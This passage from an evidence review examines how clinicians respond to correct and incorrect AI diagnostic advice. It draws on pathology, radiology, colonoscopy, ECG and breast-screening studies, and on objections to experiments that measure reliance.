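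That figure is low mainly because the AI's errors fell on cases that the pathologists also found hard. Working alone, they had been right in at most 39 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong. They gave up at least 31% of these right answers, so the low figure doesn't show that they were good at resisting errors. The table compares the trial with a hypothetical experiment in which clinicians give up right answers at the same rate, but the AI's errors are more common and fall on easier cases.

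| | Lung-pathology trial | Invented experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advice that is wrong | 2.3% | 25% |
| Clinicians' unaided accuracy on those cases | 33% | 70% |
| Right answers given up | 31% | 31% |
| Right answers lost per 1,000 readings | 2 | 54 |

The same susceptibility to wrong advice does about 24 times as much damage in the invented experiment as in ordinary practice. An experiment with planted errors can therefore estimate fairly well how often clinicians abandon right answers after wrong advice, but greatly exaggerate how many patients this affects.

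It is unclear whether clinicians are easier to mislead when errors are rare. The 31% is close to the share that physicians gave up in the study of cited guidelines, where errors were more common. But with so few readings, the true figure could easily be 19% or 46%, and the two studies differed in almost everything else. A direct test would show clinicians the same errors from a system that is rarely wrong and from one that is often wrong.

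Rare errors are probably harder to notice. In this trial, when only one of the AI and the unaided pathologist was right, it was the AI about 95% of the time. A pathologist who investigated these disagreements would find an AI error in about one in 20, and might reasonably stop investigating. The AI's errors were also on difficult cases, which the pathologists usually got wrong without the AI, so a colleague's opinion might not have helped.

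Pathologists missed many more right answers by not following the AI's good advice than by following its bad advice. The AI was right in roughly 800 of the readings they had got wrong alone, but they corrected only about 60% of those. They could have avoided more than 300 mistakes by accepting the AI's answer, compared with 12 they made by accepting its errors.

### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

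Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this opposite fault directly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of findings on chest X-rays. (Yu and colleagues had analysed data from the same experiment.) The AI's estimates were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's performance and saw its output for fifty example patients.

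The AI's estimates influenced them, closing about 18% of the average gap between their estimates and the AI's. Yet their average accuracy did not improve. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d \times \log(\text{odds from own reading})$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and their own reading (*d* = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to that reading. The radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading (estimated *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88), which the researchers call automation neglect.

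Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 50% chance of being present, and the AI's output is nine times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the two judgments were independent, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 90%. With a *b* of 0.26, the estimate rises only to about 64%.

But the radiologist's and the AI's judgments were not independent, because both were based on the same X-ray. According to the best-fitting model, the radiologists also overlooked this and treated the AI's output as entirely new evidence, even when it partly repeated what they had seen. In the researchers' model, underweighting the AI can waste its help but cannot make radiologists less accurate than they would be alone, while counting the same evidence twice can make them less accurate. The AI did make the radiologists less accurate when its estimate was uncertain, and when they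 had been confident that a finding was absent.

These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice, because a radiologist can ignore much of an AI's good advice and still abandon correct answers when the AI is wrong. If a hospital responded to the experiments with planted errors by urging staff to be more sceptical, it could therefore worsen the larger problem, which is that they ignore good advice. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better.

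### No patient at risk

Participants who know that their mistakes will hurt nobody may check the advice less carefully, which would make the experiments overstate the harm of wrong advice. Agarwal and colleagues offer some evidence against this. They offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference to the results. The participants were also about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had read the same X-rays for patients' care.

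A bonus is a poor substitute for responsibility for a real patient, but the second comparison involves real clinical work and suggests that the participants made a normal effort. However, it covers their readings in general, not their response to wrong advice.

Real consequences could also increase the influence of wrong advice. Legal worries like those of some radiologists in the brain-scan experiment could lead to more unnecessary tests in practice than in experiments. According to an editorial published with the JAMA trial and quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, the time pressure of ordinary work will probably compound the errors.

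### Missing information

Experiments that leave out the patient's history, earlier scans and blood tests probably exaggerate the harm of wrong advice, because a clinician who can check these has more chances to notice the mistake. The 16 Japanese vignettes in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* contained only the history and vital signs. The correct diagnoses included a collapsed lung and pancreatitis, which doctors would normally confirm with a scan or a blood test. A doctor misled by the AI's list before those tests might have discovered the mistake within hours.

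Agarwal and colleagues randomly gave radiologists the patient's clinical history or withheld it. The history reduced their average error by 4%, but the AI's effect was about the same with and without it, so the history did not clearly change how well radiologists used the AI. Most of the AI's output was reasonably accurate, however, so the experiment does not rule out that a history helps people catch serious AI errors.

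Written cases can also make errors easier to catch than they would be on a ward. A written case puts the relevant facts in a few sentences, whereas a doctor at work has to find them among many irrelevant ones or think to ask for them.

Doctors in the intensive-care simulation said they would stop most of the unsafe doses. The realistic setting may have helped, but the errors were also unusually clear. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of doses as safe or unsafe.

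### Few cases and an unfamiliar tool

Testing each clinician on a few cases mostly makes the results imprecise rather than biased in one direction. It can understate the harm from wrong advice if one glaring error makes participants more cautious for the rest of a short session, or overstate it if clinicians would have learned from longer use which outputs to distrust.

Evidence from long-term use is ambiguous. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stayed about the same.

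The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. The developer was also improving the software's interface during these years. If the radiologists had become less careful, experiments with new users would underestimate the harm from false alarms. The radiologists' response to negative results hardly changed. Throughout the period, they found a clot in only 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had cleared.

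Later scans did little to show whether the radiologist or the AI had been right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot against the AI's advice. In 54% of those later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The averages also hid large differences between radiologists. Even after five years, some rejected half of the AI's positive results and others accepted nearly all of them.

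Long-term use of AI could cause harm that a single-session experiment cannot detect. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomized, so something else may have caused the drop. But if AI did weaken the doctors' skills, they would also have become worse at noticing its errors.

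### Wrong readings that reached patients

For decades, doctors have used ECG machines that suggest a diagnosis, so studies of the machines' errors avoid most of these gaps. The doctors are used to the machines, can examine the patient, and make decisions that have consequences. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, looked for patients whose ECG a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. The Swedish researchers did the same in primary care, for both atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter.

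| | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a wrong computer reading | 382 | 89 |
| Doctor did not correct it | 92 (24%) | 36 of the 77 with a recorded opinion (47%) |
| Patients given inappropriate drugs | 39, including heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants | 12 given anticoagulants |

Doctors therefore fail to correct some wrong computer readings, and these errors change the treatment of real patients. The studies cannot show how many of these mistakes the computer caused, because nobody read the same ECGs without its diagnosis. Doctors in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues made many of the same mistakes unaided, and the Swedish researchers describe several of the false readings as hard to detect. Both studies of real patients also started from ECGs that the computer had labelled abnormal, so they cannot show how often a doctor missed a disorder because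 the computer had missed it.

An experiment that scores diagnoses would count every accepted wrong reading as a failure, whether or not it harmed the patient. In the Swedish study, doctors are known to have accepted 36 of 89 wrong readings, and 12 of the 89 led to unnecessary anticoagulants, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers found no major bleeding in those 12 patients.

The absence of bleeding is only weakly reassuring, though. The paper cites a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year. At that rate, 12 patients treated for a year would have about 0.3 to 0.5 major bleeds in total, so the most likely result is no bleeds, even if the treatment is as risky as usual.

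Colleagues caught some of the errors. In nine cases the primary-care doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the reading every time. Five of the 12 patients on anticoagulants later received the right diagnosis, either at a follow-up visit or from the regional anticoagulation service. Experiments in which clinicians work alone therefore probably overstate how many errors persist. But doctors who consult a cardiologist usually have doubts already, so consultation is unlikely to catch errors when the doctor trusts the computer.

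Colleagues can also pass an error on. In the study by Bogun et al., 43 patients were given a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the computer's mistake. The next doctor would have found that diagnosis in the patient's record, with nothing to show that it came from a computer error.

### Objections to measuring reliance

Some researchers doubt that experiments on reliance measure what matters. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that too many studies measure only whether clinicians trust or accept an AI's output and how well they then perform the same task as the AI. They include their own earlier work in this criticism.

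One of their objections is that clinicians may follow part of the advice or take an idea from it, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which studied AI advice on treatment, the clinicians who found the system most useful treated its output as one more piece of evidence. The objection applies to experiments that only let clinicians agree or disagree, but several others recorded finer changes. Agarwal and colleagues measured probabilities, and the 2026 sepsis experiment counted treatments close to the recommended one. These measures have not solved the problem, because partial reliance was harmful in some cases and useful in others.

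Sivaraman and colleagues also object that the AI often plays an unrealistic role. In many experiments, the clinician studies a case, gives an opinion and then sees the AI's prediction, whereas a working system may send alerts or reorder a queue. The lung-clot software sent alerts and moved scans with suspected clots to the top of the list. An effect measured in one role may not carry over to another. The ECG studies partly address this objection because they found uncorrected errors with a tool in its normal role.

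Their most interesting objection is that advice that misleads a doctor could still help the patient by prompting a test or an early follow-up. They cite the skin-cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues and the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues as studies that found wrong advice misleading. The objection is plausible when the AI reports a disease that is absent, since a test may then reveal the mistake. Unnecessary tests are a drawback, however, and ninety of the patients in Bogun's study had them. The argument is much weaker when the AI misses a disease, because a doctor who believes the patient is healthy has no reason to order a test.

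Finally, Sivaraman and colleagues point out that AI may help in ways that a diagnostic score does not capture, such as making it easier to explain a decision to a patient. Experiments with planted errors can't measure such benefits. They propose keeping reliance measures, but using them in more realistic settings and alongside other outcomes.

Randomized trials in ordinary care can capture more of the benefits. Sánchez reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomized more than 105,000 women. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), and the readers' workload fell by 44%. These totals reflect any cancers that readers missed because the AI had missed them, but they do not show how many such cancers there were or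 whether the readers would have found them alone.
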